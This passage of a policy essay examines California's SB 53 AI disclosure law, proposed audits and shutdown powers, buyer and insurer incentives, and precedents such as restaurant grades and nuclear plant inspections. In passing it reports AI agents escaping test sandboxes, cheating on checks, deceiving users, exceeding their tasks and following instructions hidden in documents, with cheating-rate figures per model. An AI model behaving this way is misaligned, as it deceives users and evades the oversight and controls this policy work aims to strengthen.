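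A duty to report every loss of control would reduce this problem, because both companies would have to give the state the same information and the second would risk a penalty for staying silent. This is a good argument for mandatory reporting, but only if the law covers the right incidents.

Other officials have reacted to the attack. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has opened an industry-wide investigation, and 15 other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, according to Myrow. In September a bipartisan group of attorneys general, including Bonta, urged Congress to regulate large AI models. SB 53 probably didn't require anybody to report the one incident that prompted all these actions.

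### From incidents to new rules

In 2024 the California Legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. It would also have clarified their legal liability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and its author, Senator Scott Wiener, returned in 2025 with SB 53, a compromise that focused on transparency.

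In September 2026, after the escapes from test environments and a public warning from a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, Newsom ordered state agencies to reconsider some ideas he had vetoed. He asked them how to put outside evaluators inside AI companies, verify the documents that SB 53 requires, and create a "kill switch" for dangerous models. He also asked them to extend the definition of a critical safety incident to events like the Hugging Face attack, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. That request suggests the governor's office didn't think the existing definition clearly covered the attack.

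Newsom had already signed two laws on auditors. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying *independent verification organizations*, outside bodies that assess the safety of AI models. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. But as CalMatters points out, neither law requires a developer to use an auditor. Newsom's order told agencies to put both laws into effect faster.

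The agencies' recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November, two days after Bonta sued OpenAI. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes their main proposal, under which the state would set minimum safety standards and independent organizations would check compliance throughout a model's training, development and deployment. SB 53 instead requires each developer to write and follow its own standards.

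CalMatters and other outlets describe several proposals that would change what officials learn and what they can do about it:

- Developers would report a wider range of incidents, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical one. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours.
- Auditors would need a state licence, which they could lose if they were not independent or competent enough, and they would give regulators their findings without redactions.
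- Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.
- Contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of a model.

A shutdown order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The emergency office would then investigate what went wrong. The office currently receives reports and can do little more than pass them on, so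 it would probably need many more technical staff to take on this role.

The recommendations would also close a gap in who counts as a large developer. SB 53 uses annual revenue, so a start-up with billions from investors but few sales can train an extremely capable model and avoid most of the law. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI, welcomed the proposal to count large spending on AI research as well. Its reaction appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), which includes only supportive comments.

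Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, praised the report but pointed out that it leaves the Legislature to decide who selects and pays the auditors. That choice could determine how honest the audits are. Rif Saurous, who works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so they can keep working with them. The report suggests that legislators consider having officials assign the auditors instead.

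None of this is binding yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, said that "the companies building this technology do not get to grade their own safety" and has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, fuller incident reporting and shutdown powers.

### Whether disclosure speeds up regulation or delays it

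Many supporters of SB 53 saw it as a first step that would produce evidence for later rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make this case in detail in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They think policymakers face an "evidence dilemma": if governments regulate too early, they may get stuck with rules that don't work, but if they wait, people may get hurt. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by making companies, which have most of the expertise, explain how they manage risk and show the evidence.

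If companies have to describe new risks as they find them, legislators can regulate the problems that exist. Without such disclosures, a legislator who wrote detailed testing requirements in 2023 would probably have focused on the dangerous things a chatbot might tell its users. Those requirements might have done nothing to prevent hundreds of agents from leaving a sandbox together.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues don't claim that disclosure is enough. They say SB 53 should not be the last word, and they want California to build up independent evaluation and make sure that the government hears about serious incidents. They also think that early decisions about implementation, such as how much detail a framework needs and how officials sort incident reports, will affect the law's success for years. (Some contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in the outcome. Tino Cuéllar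 is now at Anthropic, and Chen is at California's emergency office.)

The opposite worry is that disclosure gives politicians a reason to put off binding rules. Tech Policy Press' *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (2025) made this complaint about the expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto, in which Bommasani and colleagues first set out the "trust but verify" approach. The article argued that the report would probably stall any serious liability bill until at least 2026, because it came out halfway through the 2025 legislative session and gave no real guidance on liability. In the meantime, people harmed by an AI model would have to rely on existing law.

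The history of SB 1047 lends some support to this worry. Newsom vetoed mandatory audits and shutdown powers in 2024, and his own experts recommended both in 2026. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from the start of 2026, so an auditor might have examined OpenAI's sandbox before July, though the first audit would quite possibly have come too late or missed the flaw. Industry opinion has also shifted since 2024. CalMatters reports that more companies now accept outside evaluation, and that OpenAI and Anthropic say they will commit to it. This should make a new law easier to pass and enforce.

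But SB 53 doesn't seem to have caused that shift. Newsom responded to cyberattacks that became public through a victim, the developers' own announcements and the press. The state had not yet published any annual summaries of incident reports when he issued his order. The argument for gathering evidence first depends on the law gathering useful evidence, and SB 53 left out most of the incidents that eventually changed people's minds.

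The law did make the next step easier in some ways. Developers already had to write safety frameworks and transparency reports, so the agencies could propose that somebody verify them. The law also gave the state an office for receiving incident reports, though its definition of an incident was too narrow. Legislators may soon be able to see how narrow, because the emergency office has to start sending them annual incident reports in 2027. They can compare its figures for the whole industry with the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI alone described to the attorney general.

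## Do customers use safety disclosures when they buy?

A customer can simply buy from another developer, whereas California's attorney general has to convince a judge before OpenAI must change anything. Suppose a hospital is about to give an AI agent access to patient records when it learns from the developer's system card that the agent sometimes follows instructions outsiders have hidden in the documents it reads. The hospital could choose another supplier, insist on a stricter contract, keep the agent away from the records or wait for a better model. Other buyers have similar options.

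| Buyer | Exclude a supplier | Demand a contract term | Restrict a use | Delay adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Use another chatbot | Rarely possible, since the terms are fixed | Keep medical questions out of it | Stay with an older model while the developer offers it |
| Business | Sign with a rival | Prompt notice of incidents | Keep agents away from the payroll | Upgrade after outsiders have tested the model |
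| Cloud reseller | Refuse to list a model | Extra tests before listing | Sell it only to vetted customers | List it later |
| Government | Ban it from public bodies | An outside audit | Keep it out of power stations | Wait for official tests |

There is little public evidence that buyers act on safety frameworks or system cards. Lawyers advise them to ask for safety information, but buyers seem to care more about capability, price and the security of their own data.

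### What buyers ask for

Consumers can switch chatbots in minutes, but few will read a system card first. Even a disclosure they do read may not change what they do. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor whom Nebhnani quotes, points out that telling people they are talking to a machine may have little effect if they already know and want to talk to it anyway.

Businesses have more money at stake and staff whose job is to choose suppliers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed technology chiefs at 100 large companies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*, they said they adopted Anthropic's models because the models' capabilities were improving rapidly. More than a third of the companies preferred proprietary models to open ones, and the technology chiefs cited faster improvement, a shortage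 of in-house expertise and worries about data security. They had also come to trust the leading developers more, but that could be because the names were familiar rather than because of system cards.

Data security is a kind of safety, but it protects the customer. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026) argues that a supplier's terms on how long it keeps customer data can matter more than benchmark scores. The analyst firm GAI Insights (2026) sells a buyers' guide to 32 AI vendors. In announcing the guide, the firm promises help with pricing, contract renewals and staying free to switch vendors, but doesn't mention safety frameworks.

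After Illinois passed its frontier AI law, the National Law Review advised companies to negotiate for transparency reports, audit summaries and timely notice of safety incidents. A clause about transparency reports would add little, since developers have to publish them anyway. Notice of incidents could be much more useful, because state law covers few incidents and keeps the reports confidential. A customer whose contract defines incidents more broadly could learn about an escaped agent that was never reported to the state. But this is legal advice, and it doesn't show that any developer has agreed to such a clause.

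Most customers are in a weak position to make demands of their AI suppliers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google account for 88 percent of business use of language models, according to Observer's *The New Front Line of A.I. Governance Is Procurement* (2026). The article also says that most procurement teams lack the expertise to audit an AI system, that switching suppliers is disruptive, and that suppliers of AI agents increasingly exclude important harms from their liability.

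But customers have some leverage. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 81 percent of companies used at least three families of models, so many could move work to a rival whose models they already use. Tomei and colleagues note that some AI providers have tried to keep their sales up by offering unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses. So buyers can get protection for themselves when they refuse to buy without it.

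Companies also delay adopting new models, though apparently not for safety reasons. Only 46 percent of OpenAI's customers in the survey were using its latest models, and many companies stuck with older ones that worked well enough. Those companies would have time to read a new system card and any criticism of it before upgrading.

Many businesses get their models through larger technology companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which resell other developers' models through their clouds. Of the surveyed companies, 65 percent preferred to buy AI products from established vendors, partly because procurement was easier. A reseller has experts who can understand a system card, and it could demand more testing on behalf of thousands of customers. But it also earns money from the models it lists, and all three companies have invested in developers whose models they sell. They mostly decide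 in private which models to sell, so outsiders can't tell how much safety disclosures affect the choice.

Governments can get information that other buyers can't. Under an executive order of June 2026, American developers may let federal agencies test how good their models are at hacking, giving them access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. TechTarget's *How the AI Executive Order shifts vendor management strategies* suggests that companies ask their suppliers whether they take part in this testing. But the government keeps the threshold for the riskiest models classified, and the tests don't lead to a formal approval that a buyer could look for.

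### What restaurant grades achieved

Buyers might use safety disclosures that were as easy to read as a restaurant's hygiene grade. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within two months, a county law took effect under which inspectors gave each restaurant a grade card for its window.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used tax records to see how diners responded to hygiene grade cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5 percent more revenue than a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Inspectors might just have become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also checked hospital admissions for foodborne illness. These had fallen by 20 percent, which led them to conclude that the kitchens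 were cleaner.

This became one of the best-known results in disclosure research. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and officials often cited the fall in illness.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, began to doubt that restaurant grades had reduced foodborne illness in Los Angeles while they were designing a trial of grades in Seattle. They extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south shortly before Los Angeles introduced grades in 1998. The main cause seems to have been contamination at a single egg ranch. Cases were already falling before 1998, both in Los Angeles and in nearby counties that did not change their restaurant grading.

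Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, much of which had escaped the outbreak, so the end of the outbreak looked like an effect of the grades. Ho and colleagues compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California instead and found that admissions fell by about 17 percent in both. In 1998, reported salmonella rates fell by 41 percent in Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, and by 20 percent in Los Angeles.

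The original statistical model made the problem worse. It used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second comparison, on the assumption that they followed the same trend as foodborne illness outside Los Angeles. But admissions for the other illnesses were rising while those for foodborne illness fell.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that illness had still fallen more in Los Angeles than in central and northern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene throughout southern California. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, think this is implausible. San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York, and inspectors took months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants. Any benefit should have appeared in Los Angeles first and spread gradually, but illness fell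 across the region at the same time. They add that Jin and Leslie now accept a corrected version of the model as more trustworthy.

The outbreak seems the better explanation for the fall in illness. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the results on revenue and inspection scores, so the evidence that diners responded to the grades still stands. But it is much less clear that the food became safer, because Jin and Leslie relied mainly on the fall in illness to argue that inspectors hadn't simply become more generous. The Transparency Policy Project cites research that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

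A later experiment, run with the review website Yelp and the city of San Francisco, also found that diners respond to simple information. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, Dai and Luca (2020) report that showing hygiene scores on Yelp cut customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to others. A prominent warning cut it by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received the warning were less likely to get another.

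### Scores for AI models

At the start of December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published something closer to a hygiene grade for AI. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker compares models on 17 benchmarks. One of these measures how often an agent cheats, for example by finding a way to pass a check without doing the work. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rates across 25 scenarios:

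| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Even a low rate can cause trouble, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day in ordinary work, as Gray Swan warns in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Suppose an agent gets 20 such chances a day and cheats at the measured rate. GPT-6.2 Astra would then cheat at least once on about 15 percent of days, Claude Fable 5.2 on 57 percent and Grok 4.7 on practically all of them. (Everyday tasks may be less tempting than Gray Swan's scenarios.)

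No law required anyone to publish these figures. A developer can comply with SB 53 without publishing a cheating rate, let alone one that a buyer can compare with a rival's.

Businesses have good reason to want to compare models on safety. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, and in 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. CyberScoop reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, so buyers can't assume that the most capable model is the most honest. The institute's researchers blamed training methods. If they are right, developers can probably reduce cheating when customers complain about it.

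Using the tracker still takes some care. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most runs, but two of Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material they read. A hospital worried about leaks and a software company worried about fake test results might therefore choose different models. The tracker is also only days old, so nobody knows whether it has changed any purchases.

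Cheating agents and leaked data hurt the customer, while catastrophic risks fall mostly on other people. Buyers can compare models on those risks too. The non-profit FAR.AI began ranking safeguards against dangerous misuse in July, and *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes very large differences between leading models. But a customer has little reason to take on the trouble and expense of switching when strangers would get most of the benefit.

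Customers who buy in their own interest may still protect others to some extent. The American Enterprise Institute's *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment* argues that commercial competition has given developers strong incentives to build tools that make models behave as intended. Gray Swan thinks cheating on minor tasks is a sign of larger problems where more is at stake, and TechRadar links the Hugging Face attack to the same behaviour. So customers who avoid agents that cheat might also make developers less likely to lose control of one. Customers' choices do less to prevent misuse, because a model that does what its user wants would also obey a terrorist unless the developer added other safeguards.

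### The appeal of cheap models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The chairs called this trend a security risk. They said companies chose the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize, and gave Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026).

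The tracker gives buyers another reason for caution. Gray Swan found that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate. It also found that models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot, and one from the American company Nvidia, were among the worst for cheating.

This doesn't prove that the companies ignored safety, since they had adopted the models before the chairs' report and the tracker came out. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers also doesn't have to send its data to the developer, which may have reduced the risk it cares about most. Price doesn't always determine the choice either, since the large companies that Andreessen Horowitz surveyed increasingly preferred proprietary models. But the reasons these buyers reportedly gave for choosing either cheap Chinese models or expensive American ones had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

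### Whether a few big buyers are enough

Most customers could ignore safety disclosures and still benefit from them if a few important buyers paid attention. A supplier that changes its practices to keep one big customer will often change them for all its customers.

A customer would have to be enormous to have that kind of influence over a frontier developer. The companies in the Andreessen Horowitz survey expected to spend an average of $11.6 million each on language models in 2026. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter. If a company with that average budget had spent all of it on Claude and then left, Anthropic would have lost less than 0.02 percent of its annualized revenue, and about 59 such companies would have had to leave for it to lose 1 percent.

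A cloud reseller or a national government could have much more influence, particularly if other buyers copied its demands. SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how a supplier protects its customers' data, is a precedent. TechTarget notes that it shaped what buyers expected of suppliers before it became a legal obligation, and thinks frontier AI testing is starting to develop in the same way. From 2028 the Illinois audits will give buyers a similar document to ask for, and their insurers may press them to ask for it.

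SOC 2 security audits caught on because they protect the buyer's own data. A government has more reason than a company to pay for AI safety measures that protect strangers, because many of those strangers are its citizens and it would have to deal with a catastrophe. But a defence ministry might prefer a model that is very good at breaking into enemy networks, and ask the developer for fewer restrictions.

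Officials may also choose suppliers for reasons that have little to do with the suppliers' safety disclosures. The House chairs recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a ban would exclude these models whether their developers had excellent safety frameworks or none at all.

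## Can insurers make safety disclosures count?

A customer has little reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers, but a liability insurer has more reason to care about them because it pays when a court awards damages to strangers its policyholder has harmed. The insurer can charge a careless company more or refuse to insure it. Tomei and colleagues hope insurance will do for AI something like what it did for commercial property in disaster-prone areas, where they describe owners fitting new roofs to get better rates when premiums rose.

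Insurance can also make a company less careful, since someone else will pay for part of the damage. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that its cover encourages. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance.)

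### From a disclosure to a premium

Suppose a frontier developer applies for $300 million of liability cover. The underwriter, who decides whether to insure the company and at what price, reads its safety framework and latest system card, then asks how often its AI agents have got out of a test environment and who can switch off the monitoring.

If the underwriter puts the chance of a full payout at 2 percent a year, the expected claim is $6 million, and the premium will be somewhat higher. A safeguard that halved the chance would cut the expected claim to $3 million, so the insurer could discount the premium by about $3 million. The developer would adopt the safeguard for the discount alone only if it cost less than $3 million a year.

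Insurers have tools besides price. They can make the developer pay the first part of any loss, require constant monitoring during dangerous tests, send inspectors, and refuse a claim if the developer broke the terms. They can also exclude a particular danger from coverage or decline to insure the company at all.

| Step | Use of published documents | Confidential information needed |
|---|---|---|
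| Questions at application | Show the underwriter what to ask | The answers, including those about unreleased models |
| Setting the premium | Helpful if developers report comparable results | Full test results and records of incidents and near misses |
| Conditions of cover | The insurer can copy promises from the framework into the policy | Internal records of whether the developer kept them |
| Inspection | Little | Access to staff, systems and logs |
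| Exclusion or refusal | Can be enough | None |
| Deciding a claim | Show what the developer said beforehand | The full record of the incident |

A developer's own insurer can ask for all of this privately, so it doesn't depend much on a disclosure law. The law matters more to an insurer that covers a developer's customers. If a hospital uses an AI agent, the hospital's insurer can inspect the hospital but has no right to inspect OpenAI or Anthropic. The developer's published framework and system card may be the best information the insurer can get.

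### What insurers sell now

According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), most insurance against accidents with AI agents is *silent cover*, provided by ordinary policies that don't mention AI or charge for the risk. (The paper's contributors include people from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI.) Insurers can't offer a discount for reducing a risk they don't charge for.

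Some insurers are preparing to remove this cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American policies, introduced three exclusion forms for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a general liability policy. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for a company's products and completed work.

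Verisk's new exclusion forms define generative AI as any model trained on data that can create content such as text or code, according to the insurance agents' association Big I in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Every frontier model fits that definition, however safe it is. The broadest form treats careful and careless developers alike, so an insurer that uses it has no need to read a system card.

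Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that by July more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, but nobody could say how many had adopted them. Another insurer, Berkley, had already introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected rapid adoption, though some insurers might charge extra for the risk instead.

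A few insurers already sell explicit AI cover. Google Cloud's customers can buy cyber insurance from Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re, and Chubb advertises "affirmative AI" cover in its version. But these insurers mainly learn about the customer. Google Cloud says the insurers price policies using data customers submit about their own use and risk. Wells (2025) reports in *Google Cloud expands Risk Protection Program across EMEA* that customers can also send insurers real-time reports on the security of their cloud systems. Start-ups such as Armilla AI and Testudo sell specialist AI policies, which Trout says cover only small and medium-sized accidents with AI products.

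Less is known about the developers' own insurance. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one source said the true figure was much lower. OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money to insure itself, or creating a *captive*, an insurance company that it would own. Anthropic was using its own funds towards a $1.5 billion settlement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. These reports are more than a year old, and the developers have grown a lot since. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged more than $300 million every two days.

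There seems to be no public example of an underwriter changing a premium, or refusing cover, because of a safety framework, a system card or an incident report. The closest is a comment by Simon Hughes of the insurer Cowbell Cyber, who thinks mandatory audits of AI models would take the guesswork out of underwriting (Sellers, *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*). Trout and colleagues recommend that underwriters use audit reports and tests of how agents perform. Neither describes current practice. Underwriting is private, so some insurers may already be reading system cards, but a developer that had earned a big discount for its safeguards would have good reason to advertise it.

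### The warning from cyber insurance

Tomei and colleagues point to cyber insurance as a precedent, because insurers can charge less to companies with better security. But Schwarcz and Wolff argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that cyber insurers mostly failed to make their customers safer.

Companies didn't have to report most cyberattacks, so insurers knew little about how often attacks happened or what they cost. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed important details, such as how a company had configured its encryption. They set most premiums by revenue or industry, and a company that improved its security often saw little benefit. An insurer that insisted on a more thorough inspection risked losing the customer to a less demanding rival. When ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.

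This account is more convincing than the optimistic one because it explains why the discounts often failed to appear. AI insurers would face the same problems, and experts agree even less about which AI safeguards work.

Insurers can also make companies less open. Schwarcz and Wolff report that after a cyberattack, the lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes don't want investigators to record which safeguards were in place, in case someone sues. An insurer might similarly advise an AI developer to put less in its system cards.

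### How nuclear operators grade each other

The American nuclear industry offers a more encouraging precedent. In 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for the oil industry and described how the system worked around 2010.

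INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20, many of them on loan from other power companies, spent two weeks at the site and several more preparing and reviewing its findings. INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.

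The public never saw the grades. But once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. INPO also told the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about serious problems at particular plants.

The grades affected premiums too. Plant owners bought insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a *mutual*, or insurer owned by its policyholders. NEIL's staff could read the grades at INPO's office but couldn't take copies, and NEIL charged the best-rated sites less. A utility that left INPO would have had to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight or risk losing its insurance, and none ever left. NEIL also uses nuclear engineers to help its members prevent losses, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit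 Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiaries*.

INPO showed its power at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From 1984 its inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy them, and their concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan to restart the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs.

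In the 1980s a typical nuclear reactor produced 63 percent of its maximum output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 it produced 91 percent and usually had no automatic shutdowns, and workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. These figures come from testimony by INPO's own chief executive, Jim Ellis, in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

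It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused, because every plant belonged to it and the NRC regulated them all at the same time. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticized some of INPO's inspections as too lenient and asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. The effect of insurance premiums is even harder to isolate. The commission thought premiums gave utilities a "tremendous financial incentive" to follow INPO's recommendations, but Ellis called the INPO grade only a consideration in insurance costs. Trout thinks INPO relies mostly on peer pressure.

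Still, the case suggests that disclosure can work without being public. In Wisconsin, hospitals that received bad scores in private mostly took no action on haemorrhage. INPO's grades were also hidden from the public, but a bad one reached the executive's peers, the insurer and sometimes the regulator. Frontier developers' confidential summaries of risk from internal use don't reach their peers or insurers unless the developers share them.

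An AI version of NEIL would have to cover harm to strangers, whereas NEIL insures plant owners against damage to their own property, the cost of decontamination and interruptions to power. A meltdown would destroy an extremely expensive plant, so an owner had good reason to prevent one even if it cared nothing for the neighbours. But a terrorist who used a frontier model to make a biological weapon wouldn't damage the developer's property. In nuclear power, a separate company, American Nuclear Insurers, covered harm to strangers, and its cover was already in place when Three Mile Island melted down.

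### What frontier AI lacks

AI insurers would also have to manage without several things that nuclear insurers have:

- There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate losses, and records of smaller accidents go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues say that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, agents would be doing tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy.
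- Frontier developers have no mutual insurer and no equivalent of INPO. They do have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it has a very long way to go.
- Developers have no shared measure of safety, whereas INPO could grade every plant on the same scale.
- No law makes frontier developers buy liability cover. Each American nuclear site carries $500 million of private liability insurance, within a total pool of more than $16 billion, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

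### Losses that insurers can't carry

Insurers rely on their customers having accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss from an AI agent in any year. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and rarely more than $20 million. But if all the companies use the same model and only a defect in that model can cause a loss, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other one. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the $1 billion loss would bankrupt an insurer with $100 million in reserve.

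Three developers' models account for more than 80 percent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Asianet Newsable reported that Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said insurers couldn't afford an AI provider's mistake that turned into a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Trout and colleagues want insurers to cover far more AI risk, but they suggest that, for now, policies exclude losses caused by a failure at the company that supplied the model. That would remove from coverage the part of the risk that depends most on what frontier developers do.

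A catastrophe could also cause more damage than any policy would cover. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, and says that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. In the earlier example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of $10 trillion of damage meant an expected harm of $10 billion. An insurer that could lose at most $20 billion would expect to pay only $20 million, so even if it priced the risk perfectly, its premium would reflect about one five-hundredth of the expected harm.

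The insurer also pays only if the developer is legally liable. If a court held a terrorist responsible for an attack rather than the developer, the insurer might owe nothing. Sometimes nobody will know that AI was involved. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of a hacker who uses a model to write malware, where the victim and its insurer may never discover that a model was used.

### Whether the law could supply what is missing

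In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposed clear liability and mandatory insurance, modelled on those for nuclear power, alongside regulation. His later article recommends an insurance mandate that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages developers to form a mutual insurer.

This could help even when developers are rich enough to pay for a disaster themselves. A developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a rival, but a mutual that insured both companies would lose nothing from the delay. It would want every member to be careful, because a disaster at one would cost them all. It could also pay for safety research that no single developer would fund because its competitors would share the benefit. Trout would not let a developer satisfy the mandate with a captive like the one OpenAI considered, because a company that insures itself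 gets no independent judgement of its risk.

A mutual would still face the $20 billion ceiling. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) draws on nuclear disasters to argue that only governments can reliably ensure full compensation when claims exceed what private insurers can pay. A free government guarantee would make developers less careful, but Trout suggests that the government could charge each developer a premium based on its risk. The premium would work like a tax on danger. To set it, officials would need to know how dangerous each developer's models are, which private insurers find hard to judge.

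Better incident data might help both officials and insurers. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled records of medical malpractice claims and used them to develop best practices that helped reduce deaths sharply. Schwarcz and Wolff support SB 53 partly because reports on risks and incidents could give insurers data they lack.

SB 53 will do little of this as it stands, because it leaves out most near misses and the state keeps the reports confidential. If the first annual summary shows that developers reported three critical safety incidents, an insurer might raise premiums for the whole industry. But it couldn't tell whether one developer had all three, so a careful company would pay higher premiums for its rivals' mistakes. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should be more useful to insurers, because each will identify the developer and where it departed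 from its own framework.

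## What do journalists and watchdogs add?

Few of the customers, insurers and officials who could use a system card will read all of one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is roughly 40,000 words long and takes almost three hours to read. If 1,000 corporate customers each read it, that would take more than 2,500 hours in total, and many of them still wouldn't know whether the tests were any good. An expert who reads it once and publishes the important parts saves them most of that time.

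Omissions from a card are harder to notice because the reader has to compare the card with the company's earlier promises. Somebody then has to ask the company about them and get the answer to people who can act, much as local newspapers did with OSHA's press releases about unsafe workplaces.

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, runs a website called Watchtower that tracks how AI developers change their safety policies and whether they break them. The group publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in February 2026 and again in September.

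### Checking a release against a promise

Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes several of the Midas Project's comparisons. One concerns xAI, which in August 2025 published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher thinks loss of control is arguably a bigger danger with a coding agent.

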